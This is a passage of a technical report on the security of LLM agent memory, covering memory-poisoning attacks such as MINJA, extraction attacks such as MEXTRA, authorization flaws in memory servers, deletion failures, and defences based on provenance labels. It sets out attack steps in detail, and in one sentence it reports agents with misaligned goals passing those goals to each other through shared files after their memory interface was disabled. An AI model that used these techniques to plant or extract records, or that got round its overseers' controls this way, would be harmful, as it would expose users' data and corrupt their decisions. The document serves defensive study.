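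#### Saved FAISS data

The index on disk is a third route of exposure. Mem0 can use FAISS, a vector search library, as a local store. Up to version 1.0.11, Mem0 saved some of the accompanying data with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so a file from an untrusted source can run an attacker's code. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *CVE-2026-7597* (2026) that an attacker can exploit this remotely and that a patch exists.

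In the record, the flaw has a low severity rating on the current scale and a medium rating on the previous one. That seems reasonable, since the attacker must first get a crafted file to where Mem0 will load it. But people copy indexes between machines, restore them from backups and accept them from colleagues. Although someone who imports a set of notes expects false notes at worst, with pickle the import could give an attacker control of the computer.

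### Local and hosted embedding

A firm can avoid sending its notes to an embedding company by running the model on its own computer, but it must then choose, load and protect that model itself.

| Exposure | Local embedding | Hosted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A false note ranks above a true one | Remains | Remains |
| An outside company receives notes and queries | Removed for the embedding step | Present |
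| Stolen vectors reveal text | Remains wherever vectors are stored | Remains, and the service also has the original text |
| A malicious model runs code on the firm's machine | Present if the software loads untrusted models | Removed, unless the database still loads models named by its clients |
| A changed setting sends text to an attacker | Remains | Remains |
| A flaw in the model server leaks data | The firm must patch it | The service must patch it |

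The exposure in the last row is easy to underestimate, because a model that runs locally can still accept connections from other machines. Ollama is a popular program for running models, including embedding models, on one's own hardware. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 0.17.1 that probably affected more than 300,000 servers. An attacker uploads a model file whose stated size is larger than its actual size. While converting the file, Ollama reads past the file's end into neighbouring memory and copies the contents into the new model. The attacker then uses Ollama to send that model to an outside server.

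The copied memory can include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama's interface has no login unless the administrator adds one. A firm that chose local embedding to keep its notes private could therefore have exposed them to anyone who found the server. With a hosted service, one known company under contract would have received them. An Ollama server that accepts connections only from its own machine avoids most of this risk.

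To make local embedding safer, the administrator can download one model from a known publisher, keep that exact version, leave the option to run its code switched off, and stop clients from selecting any other model. Because software can enforce these settings without checking whether a note is true or an email is an attack, the code-execution exposure is easier to close than poisoned similarity search.

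The privacy benefit of local embedding depends on the rest of the assistant. If a hosted language model writes the assistant's responses, its provider already receives every note that retrieval puts in the context window. Local embedding would still keep that provider from receiving the notes that no search returns, which may be most of the store. If a firm uses the same provider for the language model and for hosted embedding, that provider receives more text, but no other company is involved. If the providers are different, the bookkeeper's notes go to two companies, and a break-in at either could expose them.

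## Exposure from shared and distributed memory

Hosted embedding adds an outside company to the office assistant's memory. A shared memory server adds colleagues and their assistants, who need access to the store to do their work. Sharing takes three forms, and many systems combine them:

- One store serves many users. Everyone at a firm talks to the same assistant, which draws on a common record of past requests.
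- One store serves many agents. The bookkeeper's assistant and the colleague's assistant are separate programs that read and write the same entries.
- Several machines each hold a copy of one store, and software keeps the copies in step.

The table shows who gains control over the entries in each case. Replaying an entry means bringing it back into use after someone has deleted or replaced it.

| Arrangement | Read | Write | Delete | Replay |
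|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many users | Any user whose question retrieves another user's entry | Any user whose requests the assistant saves | Any user, if the server doesn't check who owns an entry | Any user who repeats an old request that the assistant saves again |
| Many agents | Each agent, and anyone who can make it reveal what it retrieved | Each agent, and everyone whose text it reads | Each agent with a delete function | An agent that saved its own conclusions from the entry |
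| Many copies | Whoever controls a machine with a copy | Whoever controls a machine whose changes the others accept | The same people | A machine that missed the deletion and sends its old copy to the others |

### A user identifier is not proof of identity

Each request to a memory server usually carries a field, such as user_id, that identifies whose entries the request concerns. Anyone can enter any name in that field, so the server also needs authentication, which checks who is calling by requiring something only the real user has, such as a password or secret key. It then needs authorisation, a rule about what that user may do.

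In version 1.0.0 of Mem0's server, the function for deleting memories did not check who sent a request or whether they had permission. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026), a stranger could erase any user's memories by putting that user's identifier in the request. INCIBE lists only version 1.0.0 as affected, while Mend.io's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026) lists every version from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.0.7. For versions between those two, it is safer to assume that the flaw is present.

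A second, more far-reaching flaw was published in July 2026. It was in OpenMemory, another server component of the Mem0 project, whose developers had connected its memory functions without any login check. NVD's *CVE-2026-59705 Detail*, the official US record, states that a stranger could read, write and delete any user's memories. *mem0*, an advisory by the security company VulnCheck, adds that a stranger could also pause the service for everyone. In the earlier notation, p was the sender of the request, but OpenMemory applied may(p) as if p were the person named in it.

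OpenMemory's flaw has a published severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, gives the deletion flaw a lower score of 6.5 and rates its effect on data integrity as low. That assessment is reasonable for an ordinary database but may be too mild for an agent's memory. If the store holds a true and a false account number for the printing company, deleting the true one leaves nothing to contradict the false one.

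Adding a login solves only part of the problem. If the colleague logs in with a valid key but sends the bookkeeper's identifier, a server that relies on the identifier will still return the bookkeeper's notes. The server has to identify the user from the key and refuse any request that names someone else.

Assistants complicate this because one assistant often uses a single key for all its users. The server can then verify the assistant but relies on it to supply the right user identifier. Ordinary application code should fill in that identifier, because if the model does, a sentence in an email could cause it to enter another user's.

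### MINJA: planting records by asking questions

Even when logins work perfectly, one user can influence another through what the assistant learns from each of them. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents such an attack, called MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers.

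The attack works on agents that save each question along with the reasoning they used to answer it. When a similar question arrives, the agent retrieves a few of these records and uses them as worked examples. In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's records are now under B's number.
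2. The agent accepts the claim, repeats it at the start of its reasoning and looks up patient B. It saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions, each with a shorter version of the claim. The agent retrieves its own earlier records and continues to reason in the same way.
4. Eventually the attacker asks a question with no added claim, and the agent still looks up patient B.

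The last record pairs an ordinary question with false reasoning. Because the question looks like one a clinician would ask, the agent is likely to retrieve the record when a clinician asks about patient A. An employee could use the same method to make a firm's shared assistant swap two suppliers.

Dong and colleagues tested a health-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions, which approximates the rate at which it was written to memory. They later produced it for 76.8% of other users' questions about the target, whether or not every write had succeeded. This action rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Answers to unrelated questions hardly changed, except on the question-answering task, so users would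 have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The shopping agent saves a record only if the user is satisfied with the result. That filter offers little protection here, because the user who judges the poisoned record is the attacker.

The attack works only if all users share one memory bank. Dong and colleagues consider this common, but their example, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, is mistaken. That setting lets OpenAI use conversations for training and does not pool users' memories. The assumption fits an agent that learns from all of a hospital's or company's staff much better than it fits a consumer assistant.

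#### The health-record critique

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions. They repeated the attack on a health-records agent with 50 wordings of the false claim. The agent's memory was either empty or held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient.

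| Model | Empty memory, 3 records retrieved | Six genuine records, 3 retrieved | Six genuine records, 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% | 27.27% |

The percentages are action rates. The last column is also based on four attack questions instead of two, but the extra questions made almost no difference when the agent retrieved only three records.

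When the memory started empty, the agent could retrieve only the attacker's records. When the memory also held genuine records about the same patient, these competed with the planted ones, and the model could see the correct patient number in them. Retrieving ten records brought the planted ones back into the context window.

The original experiments were less idealised than the critique suggests. Dong and colleagues mixed the attack with up to 50 ordinary questions, and their health agent began with four genuine records. But they chose ordinary questions that did not concern the target, so the agent had few correct examples to counter the false ones. Genuine use also protects an agent unevenly. When they increased the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the action rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it barely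 changed for shopping.

The critique itself has narrow evidence. It used one pair of patients and one test question, and the attacker sent two to four attack questions, compared with 15 in most of the original experiments. Its agent searched by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while the original study mainly used embeddings. The two injection rates are also not comparable, because Dong and colleagues count how often the agent produces the false reasoning for an attack question, while Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues report a rate that falls when the search stops returning planted records.

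Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a hospital with millions of records, but they did not test this. The total number of records matters less than how many genuine ones resemble the question, and a newly admitted patient may have none. The 76.8% figure is too high a forecast for a busy system, but a hospital shouldn't rely on its old records to keep the rate near zero.

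### MEXTRA: extracting other users' records

A shared memory can also leak information. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called MEXTRA that recovers other users' past questions. In a hospital, those questions can name patients and describe their conditions.

One part of each attacking prompt asks for the earlier questions that the agent has retrieved as examples, and the other specifies a form in which the agent can output them. A shopping agent, for instance, can only search and click, so the attacker asks it to type the old questions into the search box. Each prompt can reveal only the few records that the agent retrieves for it, so the attacker uses GPT-4 to generate many variants.

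The researchers gave a health-records agent and a shopping agent 200 stored records each and sent each agent 30 prompts. They recovered 50 different questions from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Overlap in what the prompts retrieved was a bigger obstacle than refusals. The health agent revealed everything it had retrieved for 83% of the prompts, but the 30 prompts together retrieved only 55 different records.

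Search settings had a large effect on how much the agents leaked. When each search retrieved five records instead of one, the number of leaked questions rose from 8 to 59 on the health agent and from 11 to 32 on the shopping agent. The health agent also leaked about twice as much when it searched by edit distance rather than by embeddings. Retrieving more records also helped the attacker in MINJA, so developers of a shared memory have two security reasons to keep that number low.

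Neither agent separated one user's records from another's, and the researchers acknowledge that doing so would limit the attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures could block this kind of disclosure: splitting the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result. Running separate gateways for people who don't trust each other, as OpenClaw advises, also prevents it. But owner filters depend on reliable identification, so they would have achieved little in OpenMemory, where callers could choose any owner. Someone who takes over a colleague's account can get past all of these measures.

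### How trust passes between agents

When the colleague's assistant saves an entry, the bookkeeper's assistant reads it as shared knowledge. It did not see the email or web page behind the entry, and it may not know which assistant wrote it. An attacker can send a false notice to both assistants and needs only one of them to save it. If wᵢ is the write rate through assistant i, then

write rate for the shared store ≥ max(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

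In MPBench, Hermes stored plausible false facts nearly eight times as often as OpenClaw. If the two agents shared a store and behaved as they did in MPBench, most of the false facts sent to both would be stored, and OpenClaw's caution would do little to protect its user. The least protected writer determines the integrity of the whole store, unless the agents reading it can tell which writer each entry came from and give some entries less authority.

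Poisoned entries from other agents and from tools may also do more harm once stored. Gao and colleagues found that they corrupted later answers more often than poisoned entries from user input did.

#### What a reader does with a false shared entry

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an agent relies on shared memory. Six agents shared a memory for six rounds. Each agent read its own sources and the shared entries, then proposed claims, and an admission policy selected which claims to store. A separate agent then answered a question using only that memory. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models, including Claude Opus 5.

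When the store held one false entry and no true one to contradict it, the consumer stated the falsehood as fact in 97–99% of its answers, depending on the model. When the store also held a true entry, the consumer gave only the false value in 15% of 160 answers and both values in another 29%. The models differed more in this case, with Claude Opus 5 mentioning the false value in 16% of answers and Qwen3.5-9B in 60%. When the store held three or more false entries and one true one, the share of answers giving only the false value rose to 42%.

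The 97–99% figure is an upper extreme because the consumer had no other source and could only repeat the entry or decline to answer. But a bookkeeper's assistant is in much the same position if the only record of a supplier's account is one that a colleague's assistant saved. The experiment did not compare well-protected writers with poorly protected ones, so it supports only the part of the weakest-writer argument that concerns how readers use stored entries.

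Agreement between agents is weak evidence that a claim is true, since one agent may have copied it from another. Some policies in the experiment required two independent sources. They rejected word-for-word copies but accepted reworded ones, and the consumer then gave the false answer in 65–72% of cases. Another policy accepted only claims from authoritative types of source. It relied on the declared source type, which, like a user_id, is only as reliable as whoever fills it in. The rate of false answers under this policy was 6–9% overall, but 70% when the researchers labelled a reworded copy as a document from an official register.

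Li and colleagues admitted every claim to the shared memory and then stopped the Claude agents from reading it. The agents proposed about three-quarters fewer claims, but the number of false entries only fell from 28 to 27. In this experiment, the false entries came from the original sources, and copying from shared memory mostly added repetition.

#### Why a second agent is not an independent check

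A firm might ask a second assistant to review the first one's decisions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* with three agents sharing one Graphiti store. The store held an old policy, which it had marked as revoked, and its replacement. An executor decided what to do and recorded the decision. A reviewer answered a separate question about what the policy required, without seeing the executor's proposal, and a planner considered the next request.

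In all 810 runs, the store returned the revoked policy to all three agents. The executor took the unsafe action, which only that policy allowed, in 43.7% of runs. When it did, the reviewer also chose that action 96.3% of the time.

Even when the executor recorded nothing, the reviewer agreed with it in 81.7% of cases, because both agents used the same model and retrieved the same old policy. The executor's record accounts only for the rise from there to 96.3%. A reviewer would be more independent if it checked the original policy document.

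#### Moving an entry from private to shared memory

Some systems give each agent a private memory and promote useful entries to a shared one. Promotion can expose agents that an attacker never contacted. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that a shared write may keep or narrow an entry's audience but must never silently widen it.

In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a filter on retrieval with checks at four points: writing, retrieval, promotion and reuse by another agent. In one set of tests, their measure of damage from retrieved memories averaged 21.6% with the retrieval filter and 0.1% with all four checks. This result probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the guard received feedback after each task on whether the agents' answer was correct, which working systems rarely get.

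Agents can also share memory through ordinary files. The survey of long-term memory security describes agents whose system prompts gave them misaligned goals. After researchers disabled the dedicated memory interface, some of these agents passed the goals on through shared files. Designers checking a system for shared memory should therefore include shared folders.

### Deletion after copying

If the bookkeeper deletes a false note about the printing company's account, the colleague's assistant may already have used it in a supplier summary and a payment procedure. Last night's backup also contains it. An agent that loads its memory at the start of a session, as Hermes does, could keep using the note until the session ends. A user who wants to erase something private faces the same problem.

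In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted secrets in long conversations, had a model write memories from the conversations, and then deleted the messages that contained the secrets. Someone with access to all the files, including backups, could still recover 70 of 71 secrets written by the largest model tested. The researchers then encrypted each entry with its own key and destroyed the keys of the deleted messages. This made the original messages unreadable everywhere, but 67 secrets remained in the memories the model had derived from them.

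Products let users delete only some of these copies. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that ChatGPT users can delete whole conversations or remove information from memory summaries, and Copilot users can delete conversations and individual saved facts. It shows that deleting a single prompt is not enough, because the assistant's later replies may still contain the information. Ameur and colleagues found that the delete function in Mem0 2.2.1 writes the old text into a history table.

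Asking an assistant to forget something may not work either. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested requests in ordinary language. It reports that A-MEM, which can overwrite notes but not delete them, carried out nearly all requests to replace information, while information that users asked it to delete largely survived. *MemCut* (2026), a benchmark with 456 secrets, suggests that forgetting is also difficult because the system has to find every entry from which someone could work out a secret, including entries that never state it.

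#### Conclusions that outlive their source

Marking an entry as revoked instead of deleting it keeps the history. In the experiment with three agents, unsafe actions fell to zero when every agent's search left out revoked entries. The filter must cover every agent that reads the memory, because a reviewer whose search is unfiltered would still receive the old policy.

The filter also fails once an agent has followed the revoked policy and stored its decision as a new record. When Shen and colleagues tested this, later agents still chose the unsafe action in 71.6–83.1% of cases with the filter on, because nobody had revoked the new record. Graphiti's normal process for adding memories kept only 22 of 358 such decisions active, which reduced the range to 7.5–12.8%. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions would have a rate closer to the higher range.

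#### Copies that nobody can reach

When several agents hold copies of an error, the person who finds it may not have permission to correct them all. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a correction that reaches one agent while another keeps a rule derived from the same entry. For example, the bookkeeper can delete the shared note but cannot edit the colleague's private procedure.

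Copies on several machines can undo a deletion. If the colleague's laptop is offline when the bookkeeper deletes the note, the laptop still has it. When the laptop reconnects, simple synchronisation software may treat its copy as a new note and send it back to the server. To prevent this, the server can keep a marker with the deleted entry's number. The marker has to last at least as long as any machine might stay offline, and it should not contain the deleted text.

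#### Erasing everything derived from an entry

Ameur and colleagues propose a method, Linera, that does not need to find the copies. It encrypts every entry and makes the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it:

key(summary) = H(key(message 1), …, key(message n), the summary's own secret)

Here H is a function that mixes its inputs into a new key. If the system destroys the key of message 1, nobody can compute the key of the summary or of anything written from it. Encrypted copies in backups become unreadable too. In the tests, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered none of the secrets.

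The method erases a good deal of harmless material as well. If a user deletes a random share p of messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

With p = 1%, a memory based on 4 messages survives about 96% of the time and one based on 100 messages about 37% of the time. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of memories written from four-message windows, but 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. The system can recreate the lost memories from the remaining messages, but this requires more model calls.

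Linera cannot erase a fact that the user also mentioned in another message, or text that someone has already copied out of the system. Deletion also protects an entry only if the attacker never had the old keys. Anyone with a backup that includes the key file from before the deletion can still read the entry.

### The office assistant in three configurations

Each step in the table includes the parties from earlier steps. The colleague's row applies only if the server lets both assistants edit shared entries.

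| Step | New party | Read | Write | Delete or replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local file | The bookkeeper, and programs running under the bookkeeper's account | Every note | Any note | Any note, including old ones from a backup |
| Local file | People whose text the assistant reads | Whatever they can get the assistant to send them | Notes they can get the assistant to save | Notes they can get the assistant to change |
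| Hosted embedding added | The embedding company, and anyone who breaks into it | Every note and query it receives | No notes, but it can change which ones a search returns | It can hide a note from searches and keep a copy after deletion |
| Shared server added | The server's administrator, and anyone who breaks in | Every entry | Any entry | Any entry, including old ones from a backup |
| Shared server added | The colleague and the colleague's assistant | Shared entries, and private ones if the server doesn't check ownership | Entries that the bookkeeper's assistant will read | Shared entries, and conclusions saved from deleted ones |
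| Shared server added | People whose text the colleague's assistant reads | Whatever they can get that assistant to send them | Shared entries they can get it to save | Shared entries they can get it to change |
| Shared server added, without authentication | Anyone who can reach the server | Any user's entries | Any user's entries | Any user's entries |
| Shared server added, with copies on laptops | Whoever controls one of the laptops | Everything in that copy | Changes that the server accepts | Deletions that the server accepts, and old entries sent back to it |

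## Keeping stored text from gaining authority

Most of the attacks described so far succeed because a stored note can do more than its author had the right to do. The principle that would stop them is short: storing a text should never raise its authority. If a supplier's email may tell the office assistant a price but may not choose where a payment goes, the same limit should apply to every note the assistant makes from that email. In the earlier notation,

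allowed(stored entry) ⊆ allowed(original text)

Authority should rise only through a separate act by somebody who has it, such as the bookkeeper approving an account number. To enforce this, the software has to do something at each stage:

1. When the assistant writes a note, ordinary code records where the content came from, before a model can reword it.
2. When the assistant retrieves the note, the record comes back with it, and the application puts the text where the model expects data.
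3. When the model requests an action, code compares the record with what that action requires and refuses if it falls short.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when part of this chain is missing. A model condensed outside text into a memory, and in a later task the agent could take a high-risk action, such as a purchase, that the memory seemed to support. In one set of 30 attacks, 86.7% succeeded without protection. Filtering by source after the model had condensed the text made no difference, because the memory no longer recorded the source. When the source was written into the memory's wording but actions weren't checked, 96.7% of attacks succeeded. Checking actions without reliable source records stopped every attack, but also every legitimate action. With both source records and the check, no attack succeeded and all the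 legitimate actions went through.

That last result depends heavily on the test's design. Every legitimate high-risk action had a recorded user confirmation and no attack did, so checking the record separates them perfectly as long as the record is accurate. The failures of the partial designs are more informative.

### Provenance labels and the lowest-trust rule

A provenance label is a short record that software attaches to an entry. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems*, a guide for developers, recommends recording the source, the identity behind the write, the time and the model version. For authority, the source matters most. Xu and colleagues rank sources from least to most trusted:

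unknown < external < authenticated tool < user's history < confirmed by the user < system

The "authenticated tool" level applies to what the tool itself guarantees. If an authenticated mail tool returns a stranger's email, the email is still external content.

An entry made from several sources takes the lowest level among them:

level(entry) = min(level(source 1), …, level(source n))

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to note how the firm pays the printing company, and a stranger's email in the same session gives an account ending in 4471. The assistant saves "The user pays the printing company at the account ending in 4471." The request came from the user and the number came from outside, so

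level(summary) = min(user, external) = external

The sentence reads like the bookkeeper's own statement, and the bookkeeper did ask for a note, but the stranger supplied the number. The assistant may still mention the number in an answer if it gives the source, but it may not use the number in a payment.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the same rule in terms of labels. If z derives from x and y, its label is the join of theirs, ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), and joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted. The earlier rule about possible writers is a finer-grained version of this one.

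The idea comes from computer security in the 1970s. Military systems already had levels that controlled who could read a document, and in 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed matching integrity levels to control who could alter one. In one version, the low-water mark policy, a program that reads less trusted data drops to the level of that data and can no longer change anything above it. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe the update, where s is the program, o is the object it reads and i is the integrity level:

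i(s) ← min(i(s), i(o))

If s is a language model and o is an email, this is the rule that the office assistant needs.

### The cost of the rule

Levels under this rule can only fall. In Biba's model, a program that reads one untrusted file can lose access to the files it needs, and only a restart restores its level. An assistant's memory has no equivalent of a restart, because the labels are supposed to last.

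The damage grows with the number of sources in each summary. If a share q of the items in a typical session comes from outside, and a summary draws on n of them at random, the chance that the summary stays trusted is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 20%, a summary of 5 items stays trusted about 33% of the time, and a summary of 20 items about 1%. An assistant that reads email all day and summarises each session would soon have almost no trusted memory, even of what the bookkeeper told it directly.

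#### Separate records for each source

One remedy is to avoid mixing sources. The assistant could save two notes: "Pay on Fridays", from the user, and "An email claims that the printing company's account ends in 4471", from outside. The first note then keeps its trust level. Xu and colleagues do something similar within a single memory by giving each claim the level of its own least trusted support, so that one external claim doesn't lower the level of the rest.

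The software has to keep the sources apart, since a model that has read everything may attribute the stranger's claim to the user. A developer can run the extraction step once on the bookkeeper's messages alone and once on the email alone, so that each result has only one possible origin. But separate runs lose context. If the bookkeeper answers the email with "Yes, use that one," a model that can't see the email can't tell what "that one" refers to.

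#### Explicit confirmation

The bookkeeper can also raise an entry's level by confirming it, but designers disagree about how much one confirmation should cover. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, limits each confirmation to a single action. The approval names the tool, the value and the amount, can be used only once, and is void if anything changes before execution.

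*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trusts only what the user types and the exact values that the user, or a model acting as verifier, accepts at a confirmation gate. Once either has confirmed a value for a tool, the agent can reuse it with that tool without asking again. This saves effort, but the approval doesn't depend on the purpose, the time or the other details of the request. If the bookkeeper confirmed account 4471 for a €40 invoice, the same approval would cover a €40,000 payment to that account next year. For payments, Louck's narrower approval is safer.

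Louck also lets an agent act on an outside value if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as an internal register and the bank. Two copies of the same email would not count. When Louck removed this option, attacks still failed, but the share of useful tasks the agents completed fell from 96% to 77%.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, use labels to defend against prompt injection within a single task. Both build on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans the work and calls tools without reading untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

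CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps planning separate from outside data and gives each value capabilities that determine what the system may do with it. A plan that cannot respond to what the agent reads is safe but rigid. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, on which the tested CaMeL configurations scored zero for usefulness.

FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is more flexible. In its simplest form, the approach labels every message and permits a consequential tool call only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. One untrusted email then makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can do little for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding such data from the planner. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, to be sent to a colleague:

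1. The planner requests the emails. The application stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable, and the summary goes into a second variable.
3. The planner requests a message to the colleague, with the second variable as its content.
4. The policy engine checks the request. The recipient came from the user and is trusted. The content is untrusted, which this policy allows for a message body.

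An injection in the emails can distort the summary but cannot change the recipient. If the planner needs information from hidden text, it can request an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit, but even one bit can do harm if the question is badly chosen. "Is this email an invoice?" is fairly safe, while "Has the supplier's account changed?" lets a stranger decide whether the firm starts using new account details.

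With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. With the policies on, it completed an average of 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model. With the policies off, its extra steps reduced usefulness by 6.3% compared with the basic planner. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the extra steps better.

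#### Carrying the labels into the next session

Neither system was built around long-term memory. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) argues that FIDES loses its labels when a model's summary enters the store. This seems to be a limit of FIDES's scope, since its formal model already labels whatever a tool writes to a datastore. A memory store could extend that rule by keeping the labels between sessions.

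MemLineage keeps stored text from gaining authority by signing each memory entry and linking it to the entries it came from. In one example, an agent summarises a vendor's document, saves the summary under the user's identity, and retrieves only the summary in the next session. A defence that checks only signatures accepts the summary because its signature is valid, and lets the agent send an email that the document prompted. MemLineage traces the summary back to the outside document, marks the summary as external and blocks the email. In live tests with GPT-5.3-Codex, the unprotected agent made the sensitive tool call in 5 of 20 trials, and the protected agent made it in none.

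### Where retrieved memory belongs in the prompt

A label limits what code will permit, while the position of a text in the context window affects how much weight the model gives it. Zep's *Memory security best practices* advises developers to keep retrieved memory out of system and developer messages, because those channels carry the application's own instructions and providers give them precedence. Memory should go into the least privileged channel that the provider documents for data:

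| Interface | The developer's instructions | Memory loaded in advance | Memory fetched by a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | Instructions field or developer message | Ordinary input or user message | Function output linked to the call |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | Developer message, or system message for models without one | User message | Tool message linked to the call |
| Anthropic Messages | System prompt | User message that presents the text as data | Tool result linked to the call |
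| Google Gemini and ADK | System instruction | Ordinary user content | Function response linked to the call |

For Claude, Zep recommends the last column whenever the memory could contain a third party's words, because Anthropic documents tool results as the channel Claude treats with the most scepticism. The tool call has to be real, so a developer shouldn't present preloaded notes as the result of a search that never happened. An extra call is too slow for some applications, particularly voice assistants, so they have to use a user message, which gives a stranger's words the same role as the bookkeeper's. Moving Claude Code's memory out of the system prompt involved the same compromise.

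Placing stored text outside the system prompt makes attacks less likely to work, but it does not enforce a boundary. Zep warns that roles, tags and structured formats do not sanitise the text inside them. In the earlier experiments, poisoned entries caused leaks even when they were outside the system prompt.

A developer can also enforce trust in the search itself by having the store exclude external entries before it ranks the results. Zep advises against filtering afterwards in the application. If a search returns the ten closest entries and the application then discards eight because they are external, the model receives only two, even if the store holds more trusted entries further down the ranking. An attacker could use this to crowd out genuine memories, even if the filter removes every false one.

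### Authorising actions outside the model

Zep's central rule is that memory can be evidence for a decision but never permission to act. The model may propose a payment because a note says the invoice is due, and the application then has to establish everything that makes the payment legitimate:

1. The model requests payment of a particular invoice to the printing company.
2. The application looks up the company in the firm's supplier records and takes the account number from there, ignoring any number in the model's request.
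3. It checks whether the logged-in user may approve a payment of this size.
4. It shows the bookkeeper the amount, the payee and the account from the supplier record.
5. It sends the payment only after the bookkeeper approves it.

A poisoned note can still cause step 1, so the firm might receive a request to pay a bill early or twice, but the note can't set the account. The approval in step 4 is also more reliable than one that the bookkeeper checks against the assistant's own notes.

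Ouyang and Hou tested a version of step 2 called authority repair. When a tool request contains a value from an untrusted source and a trusted record holds the right one, the software swaps in the trusted value. On six pairs of banking tasks and attacks, the unprotected agent carried out one attack and completed two of the users' tasks. When the software refused untrusted requests, it stopped all six attacks and the agent completed four tasks. When it repaired the requests instead, the agent completed five. Six pairs are too few for a precise comparison, and the trusted values came from the benchmark's answers, which stood in for sources such as a bank's invoice records. The result is still plausible, because a corrected request lets the task continue, while a refusal may lead the model to retry the same request.

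This design depends on the supplier record being correct. If staff update it by copying details from emails, the fraudster only needs to deceive the staff. A change to the record therefore needs its own check, such as a phone call to a number the firm already had.

### Microsoft's principles and deployed controls

In June 2026 Microsoft set out five principles for AI memory, drawing on vulnerability reports by Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror:

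- Establish the user's intent and the content's origin before saving anything.
- Enforce access and isolation in deterministic systems outside the model.
- Treat each retrieval as a risk decision, and check for relevance, age and tampering.
- Give security teams a record of what changed, when, why and from where.
- Let users see how memory shapes their experience, and let them review, edit and delete it.

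Microsoft also says that Microsoft 365 Copilot already has the following controls. Classifiers look for prompt injection in content and remove it before the content is written to memory. A check called Task Adherence compares each explicit memory write with what the user intended. Administrators can control personalisation for their whole organisation. Stored memories fall under the same isolation, encryption and compliance rules as mailbox data, and investigators can search for and remove them with existing legal-discovery tools. Each memory update appears in the organisation's audit log, so analysts can set up alerts for these updates.

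These controls cover isolation and logging better than they cover authority. The classifiers can miss a plausible false fact because it contains no injection to detect. Task Adherence could catch a write that the user never wanted, but Microsoft has published no success rates for it or the classifiers. Full traceability, from the source document to the memory to its later influence, is still a stated goal. Microsoft also doesn't list a rule that blocks a sensitive action because the memory behind it came from outside, the step that made the difference in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

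### Measured defences and what they cost

The available evaluations test two approaches. In one, a model judges whether a memory seems safe. In the other, code decides by origin.

#### Letting a model judge the content

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a defence called AM-Sentry on an office assistant much like the bookkeeper's. They built agents using four models and five memory systems, including Mem0, Letta and A-MEM, and sent them 16 kinds of malicious email and calendar invitation. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the planted texts. Once retrieved, the texts changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time. The prompt-injection detectors they tried missed nearly all the politely worded versions.

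AM-Sentry has three alternative write policies and an optional screen on retrieval. The first policy, S₁, asks a model whether the memory looks useful. The second, S₂, has the model score four properties from 0 to 1 and then applies fixed formulas:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

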